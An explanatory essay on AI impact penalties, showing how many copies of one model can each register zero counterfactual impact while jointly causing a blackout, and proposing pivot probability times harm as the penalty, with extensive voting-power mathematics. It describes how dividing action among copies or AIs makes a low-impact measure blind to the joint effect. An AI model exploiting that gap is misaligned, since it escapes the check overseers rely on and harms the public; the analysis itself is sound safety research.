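# The probability of being pivotal as a measure of one AI copy's expected impact

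## Why can one AI copy's measured impact be zero while the group does great harm?

An agent's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if the agent acts and what would have happened otherwise. Some AI safety researchers want to use this quantity to restrain AIs. Designers would measure how much an AI's actions change the world and subtract a proportional impact penalty from the AI's objective, so that an action with large side effects scores worse than one with small side effects. The baseline is the world they compare against, the "otherwise" in the definition.

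People usually think of these penalties as applying to one AI in a world with no others like it, but companies run many copies of a successful model at once. Each copy is a running instance of the model, and all of them share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). When many copies act alike, removing any one of them usually changes nothing, so each copy's counterfactual impact can be zero even though the copies together do serious damage.

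The same problem arises in elections. A candidate who wins by 10,000 votes would have won without any particular ballot, even though the ballots together elected her. One answer is to evaluate each vote before the count, when nobody knows the margin and each voter has a tiny chance of deciding the result. If the result matters enough, even that tiny chance can give a single vote a large expected impact. The same reasoning might fix impact penalties for AI models that run in millions of copies.

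### How an impact penalty works

The general form of the penalty comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that appeared online in 2017. They write the AI's overall objective as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility the AI gets from its task, R is a measure of its impact on the world, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact counts against success. Their worry was that simple goals become dangerous in the hands of a very powerful system. Shutting down the internet, for instance, is a perfectly good way to filter spam. Designers could try to list everything the AI must not do, but the list grows with the AI's abilities. A penalty on impact as such would make many crude goals tolerable without the list. Armstrong and Levinstein also put an upper bound on u and none on R, so that the AI cannot accept a huge penalty in return for a huge gain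 on its task.

In their later review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) use the same formula with different letters and note that several other proposals share it. Those proposals differ in how they compute R and in the baseline they choose.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a very small chance of blocking it. R then measures how much the world in which the signal got through differs from the world in which it was blocked.

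Naiff and Goel set this baseline beside two others and find a fault in each:

- If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to undo whatever anyone else has changed since.
- If it is the world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to reverse its own earlier effects, even where people have come to rely on them.
- If it is the world in which the agent does nothing from now on, the comparison goes wrong for tasks that nobody can safely break off. A self-driving car entering a bend will crash if it does nothing.

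### The heating example

Suppose a million copies of one model each control the heating in one household. Electricity is cheapest at a certain minute of the evening, and a copy that switches the heating on at that minute saves its household $1. If 500,000 or more copies do this together, the grid fails, and the blackout costs 2 million people $100 each. The threshold, T, is the number of copies that must act before the harm occurs, here 500,000. The stakes, H, are the total harm that depends on whether the copies reach the threshold, here $200 million.

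One evening 510,000 copies switch on the heating and the grid fails, leaving 2 million people without power. It takes 500,000 copies to bring the grid down, so if any one copy had left the heating off, the other 509,999 would still have caused the same blackout. Each copy's impact on the blackout is therefore zero, and the impacts of all 510,000 add up to zero, although there would have been no blackout without the copies. Together they saved their households $510,000 and cost the public $200 million, or about $392 of harm for each dollar saved.

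Let u be the household's saving in dollars, and let R count only the harm from the blackout, also in dollars. A copy that switches on scores 1 − μ × 0 = 1, and a copy that holds back scores 0. Raising μ would not help designers who foresaw the blackout, because it is multiplied by zero. No value of μ is safe in the heating example, which makes it worse than the tuning problem that Armstrong and Levinstein describe for a single AI. They consider starting with a very large μ and lowering it until the AI does something useful, and they fear that a single step might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. A safe value may exist in their case but be hard to find.

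If a single system controlled all 510,000 heaters, its baseline would be a world with all of them off. Its R would be $200 million, and with μ at 1 its score for switching them all on would be about minus $199.5 million. It would score much higher by keeping the number switched on below the threshold. In both cases the same heaters switch on in the same minute and cause the same blackout, so the penalty disappears only because control is divided among separate copies.

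Changing the baseline doesn't help. If the baseline is the copy's own inaction, past or future, the other 509,999 copies still switch on, so the blackout happens in that world too. If the baseline is the starting state, the blackout counts as a change, because the grid was working when the copy started. But it counts as the same change whether or not this copy switches on, so the copy still chooses based on the $1. This penalty would also give the copy a reason to stop its neighbours from heating their homes, and Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because it encourages that kind of meddling.

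The measured impact is not zero at every turnout. It depends very sharply on how many other copies switch on:

| Copies that switch on | Grid | Total harm | Difference made by each of those copies | Sum of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | holds | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 500,000 | fails | $200 million | $200 million | $100 trillion |
| 500,001 | fails | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
| 510,000 | fails | $200 million | $0 | $0 |

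If exactly 500,000 copies switch on, any one of them could have prevented the blackout by holding back. Each is therefore charged the full $200 million, and the charges add up to 500,000 times the actual harm. If one more copy switches on, no single copy could have prevented the blackout, so every charge drops to zero. A penalty based on the difference each copy actually made is thus far too large at exactly 500,000 and zero at any higher turnout.

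### An early warning, and the scale of deployment

Armstrong and Levinstein list this gap among the known issues at the end of their paper. They warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact through their individual decisions, even if no single AI did. They discuss the risk in a few sentences, without a worked example. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but describe this as a patch for one particular issue.

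An earlier example in the same paper uses this effect deliberately. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since saving the planet is a very large impact. The example therefore uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, one supplying the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so each AI can supply its own coordinate and still count as low-impact. Since both are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

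Armstrong and Levinstein want this result, and they argue that the penalty would still stop either AI from slipping something dangerous into its answer. Their case is still closely related to the blackout, because in both cases the joint effect is missing from every individual measurement. Each coordinate has no measured effect because the calculation leaves out the other AI's contribution, whereas each heater has none because the other copies' contributions are already more than enough. The laser's designers wanted the joint effect, but the heating copies don't aim to cause a blackout and are each acting only to gain a dollar.

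One company already runs tens of thousands of AI agents at once, which helps in judging how realistic a million copies is. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to company figures reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These agents may not all run the same model, and the count excludes everything that Anthropic's customers run.

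A million copies of a program that schedules a household's heating is a modest number compared with what AI hardware could soon support. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. A heating program would hardly need the most capable model. The estimate is based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It describes capacity, and slow construction of data centres could delay the use of that capacity.

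### Pivotal acts and expected impact

An act is pivotal if, without it, the group would not have reached the threshold. Writers on voting call such an act "decisive". In the heating example, a copy that switches on is pivotal when exactly 499,999 others (T minus 1) also switch on. Otherwise the copy's choice doesn't affect the outcome, because the grid survives if fewer others switch on and fails if more do.

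When the copy chooses, it does not know how many others will switch on. The cheapest minute is the same for everybody, but some copies won't switch on then because their household is away or already warm. The copy can only forecast the number, and the probability it assigns to exactly 499,999 others switching on is the pivot probability, p.

The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 has an expected value of $5, although nobody who holds the ticket will ever receive $5. For the copy there are two cases. With probability p its act makes a difference of H, and with probability 1 − p it makes no difference, so that

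expected impact = p × H + (1 − p) × 0 = pH.

The proposal is to count pH (the probability that a copy is pivotal, times the harm) against each copy, instead of the actual difference it makes. On the evening when 510,000 copies switched on, each copy's actual difference was zero. But if a copy could not rule out that exactly 499,999 others would switch on, the amount counted against it when it made its choice would have been above zero.

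Armstrong and Levinstein have their own reason for judging impact in advance, which they illustrate with an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because there were apricots and not biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They hold that the choice of breakfast should not count as high-impact, since all sorts of minor effects could have swung such a close election. They therefore look for measures of what one can predict.

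That reasoning is a valid excuse for the breakfast but not for the heating. Nobody could have predicted whether apricots would help Alice or Bob, so the possible effects in the two directions roughly cancel. Switching on a heater always adds load. In this example, it may cause a blackout but can never prevent one, so nothing offsets the possible harm, however small its probability.

The penalty depends on the copy's uncertainty about what the other copies will do. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, the AI calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates. If a copy could observe or perfectly predict that 509,999 others were about to switch on, its probability p of being pivotal would be zero, and so would its penalty. Its expected impact would then equal the actual difference it makes, which is the measure that expected impact was meant to replace.

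For a copy without one, the choice depends on p. With μ at 1, the copy gains $1 by switching the heating on and is charged p times $200 million, so the gain and the charge are equal when p is one in 200 million. If p is one in a million, the charge is $200 and the copy leaves the heating off, but if p is one in a billion, the charge is only 20 cents and the copy switches it on.

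## How likely is it that one act among millions decides the outcome?

With μ at 1, a heating copy holds back only if p, its chance of being pivotal, is above one in 200 million. Voting analysts use two standard models to estimate p. For a group of a million, their estimates range from about one in a thousand to one in 10⁹⁰. Nearly all of that range comes from one assumption about whether the forecaster already knows how inclined the group is to act.

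### Independent agents with a known probability

Suppose that each of n other agents acts with the same known probability q, and that they decide independently, so that one agent's choice tells a forecaster nothing about the rest. The probability that exactly k of them act is

P(k) = C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k agents out of n. One more act is pivotal when k equals T − 1. In the heating example that means 499,999 of the 999,999 other copies, which is as good as half.

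If q is 0.5, every pattern of acting and not acting is equally likely, and p is the fraction of patterns that split the group in half, C(n, n/2)/2ⁿ. Stirling's approximation for large factorials turns this into

p ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For a million agents, the probability p that one agent's choice is pivotal is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. It is this high because independent choices largely cancel out. The number of agents who act has a standard deviation of only √n/2, or 500, so it almost always falls within 1,500 of the halfway point, and the middle count is the most likely.

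If q is 0.51 instead, the expected number is 510,000 and the standard deviation is still about 500, so the threshold is 20 standard deviations away. The height of a bell curve at z standard deviations from its centre is e^(−z²/2) times its peak height. At 20 standard deviations the factor is e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and multiplying it by 0.0008 gives a p of about 10⁻⁹⁰.

The fall is exponential in n because the distance to the threshold is proportional to n and the standard deviation to √n, which makes z² proportional to n. At q = 0.51, each additional 11,500 agents makes p about ten times smaller. Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, state the general rule for this model: p shrinks like 1/√n when the expected margin is zero, and exponentially in n otherwise.

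Published estimates of the power of a vote differ just as widely. In *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord traces two of them to this model. In 1965, John Banzhaf set q at exactly one half and got roughly 1 in √n. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), Jason Brennan got about 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹ for a US presidential election, which is what the model gives if q is a plausible-looking 50.5%.

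### Uncertainty about the whole group

A copy that expects 51% of the others to switch on can't rule out 49% or 54%. A cold front or a televised football match could move all the households in the same direction. This aggregate uncertainty doesn't average out as the group grows, because it concerns the group's overall tendency, which is no easier to predict in a larger group.

I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer in 1975, and Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild in 1981, built this into the calculation by treating q as unknown. In the simplest case, a forecaster considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaging P(k) over those values gives exactly 1/(n + 1) for every k.

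We can show this without calculus by drawing n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is q, and each of the other n belongs to one of the other copies, which acts if its number is below q. Since q is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, the number of copies that act is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n, and each count has probability 1/(n + 1). With 999,999 other copies, the probability p of being pivotal is exactly one in a million.

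| Number of other agents | p if q is 0.5 | p if q is 0.51 | p if every share is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 10,001 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 190 billion | 1 in 100,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | 1 in 1,000,001 |

Most forecasters know more than that. Suppose a copy thinks the share of others who switch on is equally likely to be anywhere from 41% to 61%. About 200,000 counts lie in that range, so each has a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Moving the centre of the range from 51% to 50% would not change p, whereas in the first model the same move changed it by a factor of about 10⁸⁷.

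The general formula is

p ≈ f/n

where f is the density at the threshold, meaning the forecast probability per unit of share in that neighbourhood. In the 41-to-61 forecast, f is 1/0.20, or 5. The economists Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, derive the formula for an election with v votes as f(½)/(v + 1). When v is large, only values of q very close to one half have any real chance of producing a tie, so the forecast's density at one half is all that matters.

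The first model is an extreme case of the second, in which the forecaster knows q exactly and the only uncertainty comes from the copies' independent choices. For a million copies, that gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The next table assumes a bell curve around a forecast of 51% and varies only the standard error.

| Standard error of the forecast share | Density f | p | Charge pH |
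|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4.0 | 1 in 250,000 | $790 |
| 3 points | 12.6 | 1 in 79,000 | $2,500 |
| 1 point | 24.2 | 1 in 41,000 | $4,800 |
| 0.5 points | 10.8 | 1 in 93,000 | $2,200 |
| 0.2 points | 0.0007 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 15 cents |
| 0.05 points | 10⁻⁸⁴ | 1 in 10⁹⁰ | nothing |

Better information at first raises p, the probability of being pivotal, because it concentrates the forecast around the threshold, but further improvement reduces p to almost nothing. As the forecast's uncertainty narrows to half a point, the charge stays in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 0.2 points, it is less than the dollar the copy would save.

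The low figures depend heavily on using a bell curve, which has very thin tails. A t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom looks similar in the middle but makes extreme results more likely. With the same centre and a scale of 0.2 points, it gives a p of about 1 in 750,000 and a charge of about $265 instead of 15 cents. When the threshold is far out in the tail, the designer's choice of curve can determine whether the penalty works.

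### Which model fits real elections?

If each voter independently chose between two candidates with equal probability, the typical percentage margin would shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so large elections would be extremely close. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this by fitting a curve proportional to n^α to the margins in every US state at every presidential election from 1960 to 2000. The independent-voter model implies an α of −0.5, while α would be 0 if closeness were unrelated to size. The best fit was −0.16.

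They repeated the exercise for the US House and Senate, state legislatures and European national elections, and every fitted α was closer to 0 than to −0.5. Together, the results suggest an α of about −0.1, which makes p proportional to n^−0.9, close to the 1/n of the second model.

This happens because voters swing together. A recession or a scandal moves opinion across a whole country, and smaller shifts move a region or a state. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so if it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much. Neither election results nor forecasts show such a large difference. Gelman and colleagues then removed the swings from the data. They adjusted each year's congressional district votes so that the national vote was even, shuffled the districts at random among the states, and refitted the curve. α was then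 −0.494, almost exactly what independent coin flips would produce. The coin model therefore fails because it assumes that votes are independent, not because its mathematics is wrong.

State election results are much harder to forecast than they would be if voters chose independently. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) calculate that with independent choices, the result in a state with 160,000 voters, fewer than any state had in 1992, would vary by 0.125 percentage points. Their forecasts for individual states missed by about 3 points.

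Very small estimates of p also clash with the record of close results. Ord cites the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where 2,461,708 people voted and control of the upper house came down to a single vote in one province. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, object to a review of voting theory that put the chance of a decisive vote as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. They point out that margins of under 1,000 votes settled more than 500 congressional elections in the past century. For a close election they suggest a p of about 10/n. (Estimates in this literature can differ by a factor of two, because casting a vote for one side moves the margin half as far as switching from the other side.)

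Brennan answered his critics in *On the probability of being decisive*, a 2012 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. He allowed that the statistical estimates might be right, but complained that Gelman had not explained what was wrong with the formula he had used, which came from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. Ord's explanation seems to settle the question. Setting q at 50.5% assumes a close election that is not a tie, which makes a tie very unlikely. If q can instead fall anywhere from 40% to 60%, the astronomical figures disappear.

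Defenders of the coin model also reply that a constitution should treat all voters alike and ignore the political habits of the moment. Gelman and colleagues accept this principle but deny that it supports the model, because a model can treat all voters alike and still allow their votes to be correlated. Either way, the principle is irrelevant to a heating copy, which needs the best available forecast of what the other copies will do this evening.

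### A floor under the pivot probability

Estimating f takes data. Ord found a lower bound for p that needs only two numbers, the number of other voters n and the underdog's chance of winning, u. His one substantive assumption is that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. The bound is

p ≥ 2u/n.

For the proof, let n be even, so that a vote is pivotal when the others split exactly in half. There are n/2 possible counts on each side of that tie. Since the forecast has only one peak, at least one side does not contain it, and on that side the probabilities never fall as the count approaches the tie. Each count on that side is therefore at most as probable as the tie, so their total probability is at most p × n/2. That total is also the chance that the candidate ahead on that side wins, which is at least u. Hence p × n/2 ≥ u, and rearranging gives the bound.

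In an evenly matched election, the underdog's chance of winning, u, is about one half, so p is at least about 1/n. If u is 10%, p is at least 1/(5n), and if u is 1%, p is at least 1/(50n).

In the heating example, the underdog is the less likely outcome, blackout or no blackout. If the grid has a 1% chance of holding, p is at least 1 in 50 million and the charge is at least $4. The bound keeps the charge above the dollar that a copy saves as long as the underdog's chance is more than 1 in 400. Below that, the bound no longer guarantees that the copy will hold back.

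The threshold need not be at the halfway point. In the worst case, the peak is on the side of the threshold with fewer counts, so the probability u is spread over the larger number of counts on the other side. If the grid failed only when 800,000 of the million copies switched on, p would be at least u divided by about 800,000.

Ord acknowledges that Zach Barnett published a similar argument in 2020. Barnett's assumptions are slightly stronger. He assumes that the underdog has more than a 10% chance of winning, and is more likely to win by under 10 points than by over 10. There is then at least a 5% chance that the result is one of the n/20 counts nearest the tie on the underdog's side, and the same reasoning raises the lower bound to about 1/n.

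The most worrying assumption is that the forecast has a single peak. The proof fails if the forecast has one peak on each side of the threshold and almost nothing between them. Ord thinks such a forecast is very implausible for an election. He adds that a forecaster who expects a landslide, but doesn't know for whom, can often still apply the bound. If whichever side is behind has a 5% chance of winning, p is at least 1/(10n). Copies that share weights and receive the same price signal could produce a two-peaked forecast much more easily than voters could.

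Ord's bound allows p to be below 1/n when u is small enough, though some readers took it to mean that p can never be that low. Andrew Gelman discussed the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, on his blog Statistical Modeling, and in the comments he gave California's presidential vote as a counterexample to that reading. With 15 to 20 million voters expected, the chance of a tie there was far below 1 in 20 million. This is consistent with the bound because u is tiny in a state that so firmly favors one side.

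### Recounts and blurred thresholds

Close elections go to recounts and courts, which suggests an objection: perhaps no single vote ever decides anything. Mulligan and Hunter looked up newspaper reports on ten American elections whose recorded margin was one vote or none. In five of them the recorded figures stood. In the others, later counts or events replaced them:

- A 1910 contest for the US House in New York was tied until a recount exposed an arithmetic error, which made it 20,685 to 20,684. The winner then reported that five more of his votes had turned up, and both parties accepted that it had not been so close.
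- A Massachusetts recount in 1982 turned a one-vote margin into 31 votes.
- In North Dakota in 1978 a second recount reversed the result, and the other candidate took office.
- A Wisconsin judge settled on a margin of two votes in a 1968 contest.
- Rhode Island held a fresh election after a tie in 1978.

Gelman and colleagues prove in an appendix that none of this matters much to the expected value of a vote. Let W(k) be the chance that a candidate ends up in office when k of the other voters truly voted for her. Far below half W is 0, far above half it is 1, and in the disputed zone between them it is some intermediate number. One more vote raises her chance by W(k + 1) − W(k), so its expected effect is

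Σ P(k) × [W(k + 1) − W(k)].

If the disputed zone is narrow compared with the uncertainty of the forecast, P(k) is nearly constant at f/n throughout the zone, so it can be taken outside the sum. The small increases in W across the zone then add up to 1, because W rises from 0 to 1. The expected effect is therefore f/n, just as with a perfect count.

Suppose an election has a million voters and an f of 5, and lawyers dispute any count between 495,000 and 505,000. Suppose also that a candidate's chance of winning the dispute rises evenly across that zone. An extra vote for her inside the zone raises her chance by 1 in 10,000, and the count has a 5% chance of landing there. Multiplying the two gives 5 in a million, which is f/n. Compared with an election decided by an exact count, the voter has a much larger chance of making a much smaller difference, and the expected value is the same.

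### Estimating the chance of an event nobody has seen

No US presidential election has ever been decided by one ballot, so nobody can estimate p by counting such cases, but close elections are common enough to count. Gelman and colleagues' 1998 paper covered 20,597 US House elections between 1900 and 1992. The margin was under 1,000 votes in 585 of them, under 100 in 49, and under 10 in 6. If a margin of one vote is about as likely as any other particular small margin, the expected number of elections decided by a single vote over the whole period is roughly 0.5. That makes p about 1 in 41,000 for a House election picked at random.

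Mulligan and Hunter counted actual one-vote results, which makes it possible to check such extrapolations. Among 16,577 contested House elections from 1898 to 1992, they found one decided by a single vote, the New York contest of 1910. Among 40,036 of the much smaller elections to state legislatures from 1968 to 1989, they found two ties and seven one-vote margins. In the state data, 88 elections had margins of nine votes or fewer. If these were spread evenly, 13 or 14 would have been ties or one-vote margins, but only nine were. Recounts may explain part of the shortfall, since they tend to widen the narrowest margins slightly.

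Mulligan and Hunter's counts also support the 1/n rule. They sorted the state elections into 50 groups by size and used all margins up to 100 votes to estimate how often each group produced a one-vote result. This frequency was roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes cast, and at 20,000 votes it implies an f of about 2. The rule fitted House elections only above 30,000 or 40,000 votes. In smaller House elections the frequency rose with size, perhaps because close contests draw more people to the polls. In the version published in 2003, one in 89,000 votes in congressional elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote, compared with one in 15,000 in state legislative elections.

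That average lumps close races together with hopeless ones. A voter, or a copy, wants the p for the case at hand, and Gelman and colleagues got this from a forecasting model. In a presidential election a vote is decisive only if it decides the voter's state and that state's votes in the Electoral College then decide the presidency. Their calculation for 1992 went as follows:

1. They fitted a regression to state results from 1948 to 1988. Its predictors included polls taken two months before the election, economic growth, the president's approval rating and each state's past votes. It had separate error terms for the nation, the region and the state, so that states could swing together.
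2. For each state they read off the forecast density at 50% and divided it by the expected number of voters. This gave the chance of a tie in the state.
3. They added the imagined tie to the data as if it had happened, re-estimated the model, and simulated the other states 1,250 times to see how often the tied state would decide the presidency. A tie in strongly Republican Utah, for instance, would almost certainly mean that the Democrat had already won nationally.
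4. They multiplied the two probabilities.

In 1992, p was about 1 in 10 million in most states and 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont. In landslide years such as 1964 and 1984, it was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions, but the researchers trusted those figures less because they depend on the tail of the forecast. For a simple national popular vote with a forecast of 51.5%, a standard error of 5.6 points and 92 million voters, they calculated that f is about 6.9 and p is 1 in 13.3 million.

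The same paper contains a rougher check that needs no regression. The Democratic share was between 48% and 52% in 18% of the state results, so f was about 0.18/0.04, or 4.5. Designers of the heating copies could make the same estimate from records of past evenings. If turnout had come within two percentage points of the threshold on 18% of those evenings, p would be about 4.5 in a million. The records would not need to include an evening that ended at exactly 500,000.

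Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, applied the forecasting method a week before the 2008 presidential election, using state forecasts based on the latest polls. The average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

For the 2016 election an analyst who publishes as pakremp repeated the calculation with an election-day forecast. He used the fatter-tailed t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom for the chance of a tie. A selection of his results shows how the two probabilities combine:

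| State, 2016 | Chance that its electoral votes are critical | Chance of a tie if they are | Chance that one vote decides the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| Texas | 11% | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
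| Wyoming | under 1% | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 30 billion |

The presidency was more likely to depend on California than on any other state, but a voter in New Hampshire was about 7,000 times as likely to decide the election as a voter in California, because hardly anyone doubted how California would vote. For this reason, Ord warns against reading his formula as a general case for voting. The average chance across a country may be near 1/n even when a few voters in marginal places have most of the total chance and the majority have very little.

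## When do larger stakes make up for a smaller chance?

As a group grows, each member's chance of being pivotal falls, so pH can hold steady only if the stakes grow too. Political scientists and economists worked out when the stakes grow enough to make up for the smaller chance while trying to explain why anybody votes in a large election.

### What a selfish voter can expect

The calculus of voting goes back to Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In its usual form, voting pays if

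pB − c > 0

where p is the pivot probability, B is the benefit to the voter if the preferred candidate wins, and c is the cost of voting, mostly time and trouble. A heating copy faces the same sum in reverse. It gets a certain dollar and takes a small chance of a large harm, while a voter pays a certain cost for a small chance of a large benefit.

Suppose a million people vote and forecasters expect each candidate to get between 47% and 53%. The margin could be anything from 6 points one way to 6 points the other, a range of 0.12, so Edlin and colleagues put p at 1/(0.12n), or 1 in 120,000. (This is half of f/n because the voter adds a vote instead of switching one.) If the result is worth $10,000 to the voter personally, the expected gain is about 8 cents. *A Rational Choice Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt, 2012) starts from the cost of voting. Somebody who spends $5 to vote, with a 1 in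 25,000 chance of changing the result, would have to gain $125,000 from the change to break even.

A larger electorate gives a selfish person less reason to vote, because p, the chance of being pivotal, falls while the selfish benefit stays the same. Yet millions of people vote. In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Riker and Ordeshook (1968) noted that earlier theorists had concluded that voting usually isn't worth the effort. To explain why people vote anyway, Riker and Ordeshook added a term for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. Voters get that satisfaction whatever the result, so it doesn't depend on p. Edlin and colleagues object that it therefore doesn't explain why more people vote when they expect a close race.

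### Counting everyone whom the result affects

Edlin and colleagues keep the calculus and change what goes into B. A voter may care about other people as well, so that

B = B_self + αN × B_soc

where N is the number of people whom the election affects, B_soc is the average benefit to each of them as the voter sees it, and α is the weight the voter gives to other people's benefits compared with their own. A selfish voter has an α of zero. For the pivot probability they write p = K/n, where n is the number of voters and K measures how close the race is likely to be. Multiplying the two gives

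pB = K × (N/n) × (αB_soc + B_self/N).

In a large population, B_self/N is close to zero, so the selfish part drops out. The rest depends on N/n, the number of people affected per voter, not on the size of the country.

With the same forecast of 47% to 53%, suppose that one person in three votes and that the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen. The expected benefit of a vote to all N citizens is $10N divided by 0.12 × N/3. The N cancels, leaving $10/0.04, or $250. The table compares this $250 with the expected gain of a selfish voter who has $10,000 at stake.

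| People affected | Voters | p | Benefit to everyone if the better candidate wins | Expected benefit to everyone | Expected benefit to the selfish voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,200 | $300,000 | $250 | $8.33 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | $30 million | $250 | 8 cents |
| 300 million | 100 million | 1 in 12 million | $3 billion | $250 | under 0.1 cents |

A voter with an α of 0.1 counts the $250 as $25 and should vote if voting is less than $25 worth of trouble to them. In an impact penalty, μ has the same role as α.

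A rational person in a large electorate should therefore vote for what they think is good for everyone, even if they are mostly selfish. In a national election, personal gain adds almost nothing to the expected benefit of voting, whereas one of four shareholders in a private company might sensibly vote for their own interest. Edlin and colleagues point to surveys that fit this. In the 2001 British Election Study, 25% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families, while 66% thought it was a good way to get them for groups such as pensioners. National elections also draw more voters than local ones, although a single vote is much less likely to decide them. Edlin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and say a rigorous test was beyond the scope of their paper.

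The economist John Quiggin had made the same claim about size in academic papers, including one from 1987. On the blog Crooked Timber, Quiggin (2005) welcomed the new paper as the one he had been meaning to write for years.

### Why concern for others is not enough

When the stakes grow in proportion to the number of voters, n, they make up for the smaller chance of being pivotal, p, only if p falls no faster than 1/n. This requires uncertainty about how the electorate as a whole leans. If voters are independent and their probability of favoring each side is known, p falls exponentially, faster than the stakes grow, unless the race is exactly even. In an exactly even race, p falls only as 1/√n, so the expected value of a vote rises as the country grows.

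Evren (2012), in *Altruism and Voting*, proved a result of this kind for an election in which people may stay at home. In his model everyone has a private cost of voting. Selfish people abstain, and an altruist votes if the cost is lower than the expected contribution of the vote to everyone's welfare. What happens in a very large electorate depends on what people know about the share of altruists among each candidate's supporters:

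- If the shares are uncertain, the highest cost an altruist will pay settles at an amount above zero, and many people vote.
- If everyone knows the shares, they are equal, and one candidate has more supporters, that cost falls to zero and so does turnout, however much the altruists care.
- If everyone knows the shares, they are equal, and the supporters divide exactly in half, it rises without limit.

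Myatt's model instead treats the candidates' popularity as uncertain. In his example, 75,000 of a region's 100,000 inhabitants may vote, and a poll puts the leader's support between 57% and 62% with 95% confidence. If people are willing to vote for a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the result, the model predicts a turnout of over 50%. In a region of a million, the same turnout requires people to be willing to vote for a 1 in 25,000 chance. A selfish voter would need to gain $125,000 from the result to vote at those odds, but very little altruism can replace that gain. If a voter thinks the better candidate will improve each inhabitant's life by $250 a year for five years, the total benefit is $1.25 billion. A voter who values benefits to others at one ten-thousandth of benefits to themselves would value that total at $125,000.

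Myatt agrees with the conclusions of Edlin and colleagues but complains that they offer no full model or proofs. A full model has to let turnout and p determine each other. In Myatt's model, supporters of the underdog vote at a higher rate, which narrows the expected gap and raises p. Edlin and colleagues describe a simpler feedback, in which lower turnout raises N/n and makes each vote worth more, giving some nonvoters a reason to vote. In their illustration, turnout stays between 20% and 80% while the importance of the election varies a hundredfold.

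### Parfit and Barnett

In philosophy, Parfit (1981) gave a shorter version of the N/n argument in *Correspondence*, a two-page letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He was answering two essays which claimed that an act utilitarian, who judges each act by its total expected benefit, should ignore tiny chances. Parfit took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and multiplied it by the better candidate's average net benefit to an American and by the number of Americans. With more than 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of a vote is more than twice that average net benefit.

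Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, turned this into a proof. Let b be the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate and d the chance that a vote makes or breaks a tie. A tie already gives each candidate half a chance, so the expected benefit of a vote is ½ × b × N × d. Barnett shows that this exceeds the cost of voting, c, under two conditions:

- Stakes: the benefit per citizen is more than twice the cost of voting (b > 2c).
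- Chances: the probability of a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens (d ≥ 1/N).

The second condition makes N × d at least 1, so the expected benefit is at least ½b. The first condition makes ½b greater than c, so the expected benefit is greater than c.

Barnett argues that real elections often meet the stakes condition, but not when the candidates have similar policies or favour different groups by equal amounts. The US government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year in taxes. If one candidate would spend it 5% more efficiently, the difference is $500 per citizen, far more than most people lose by voting.

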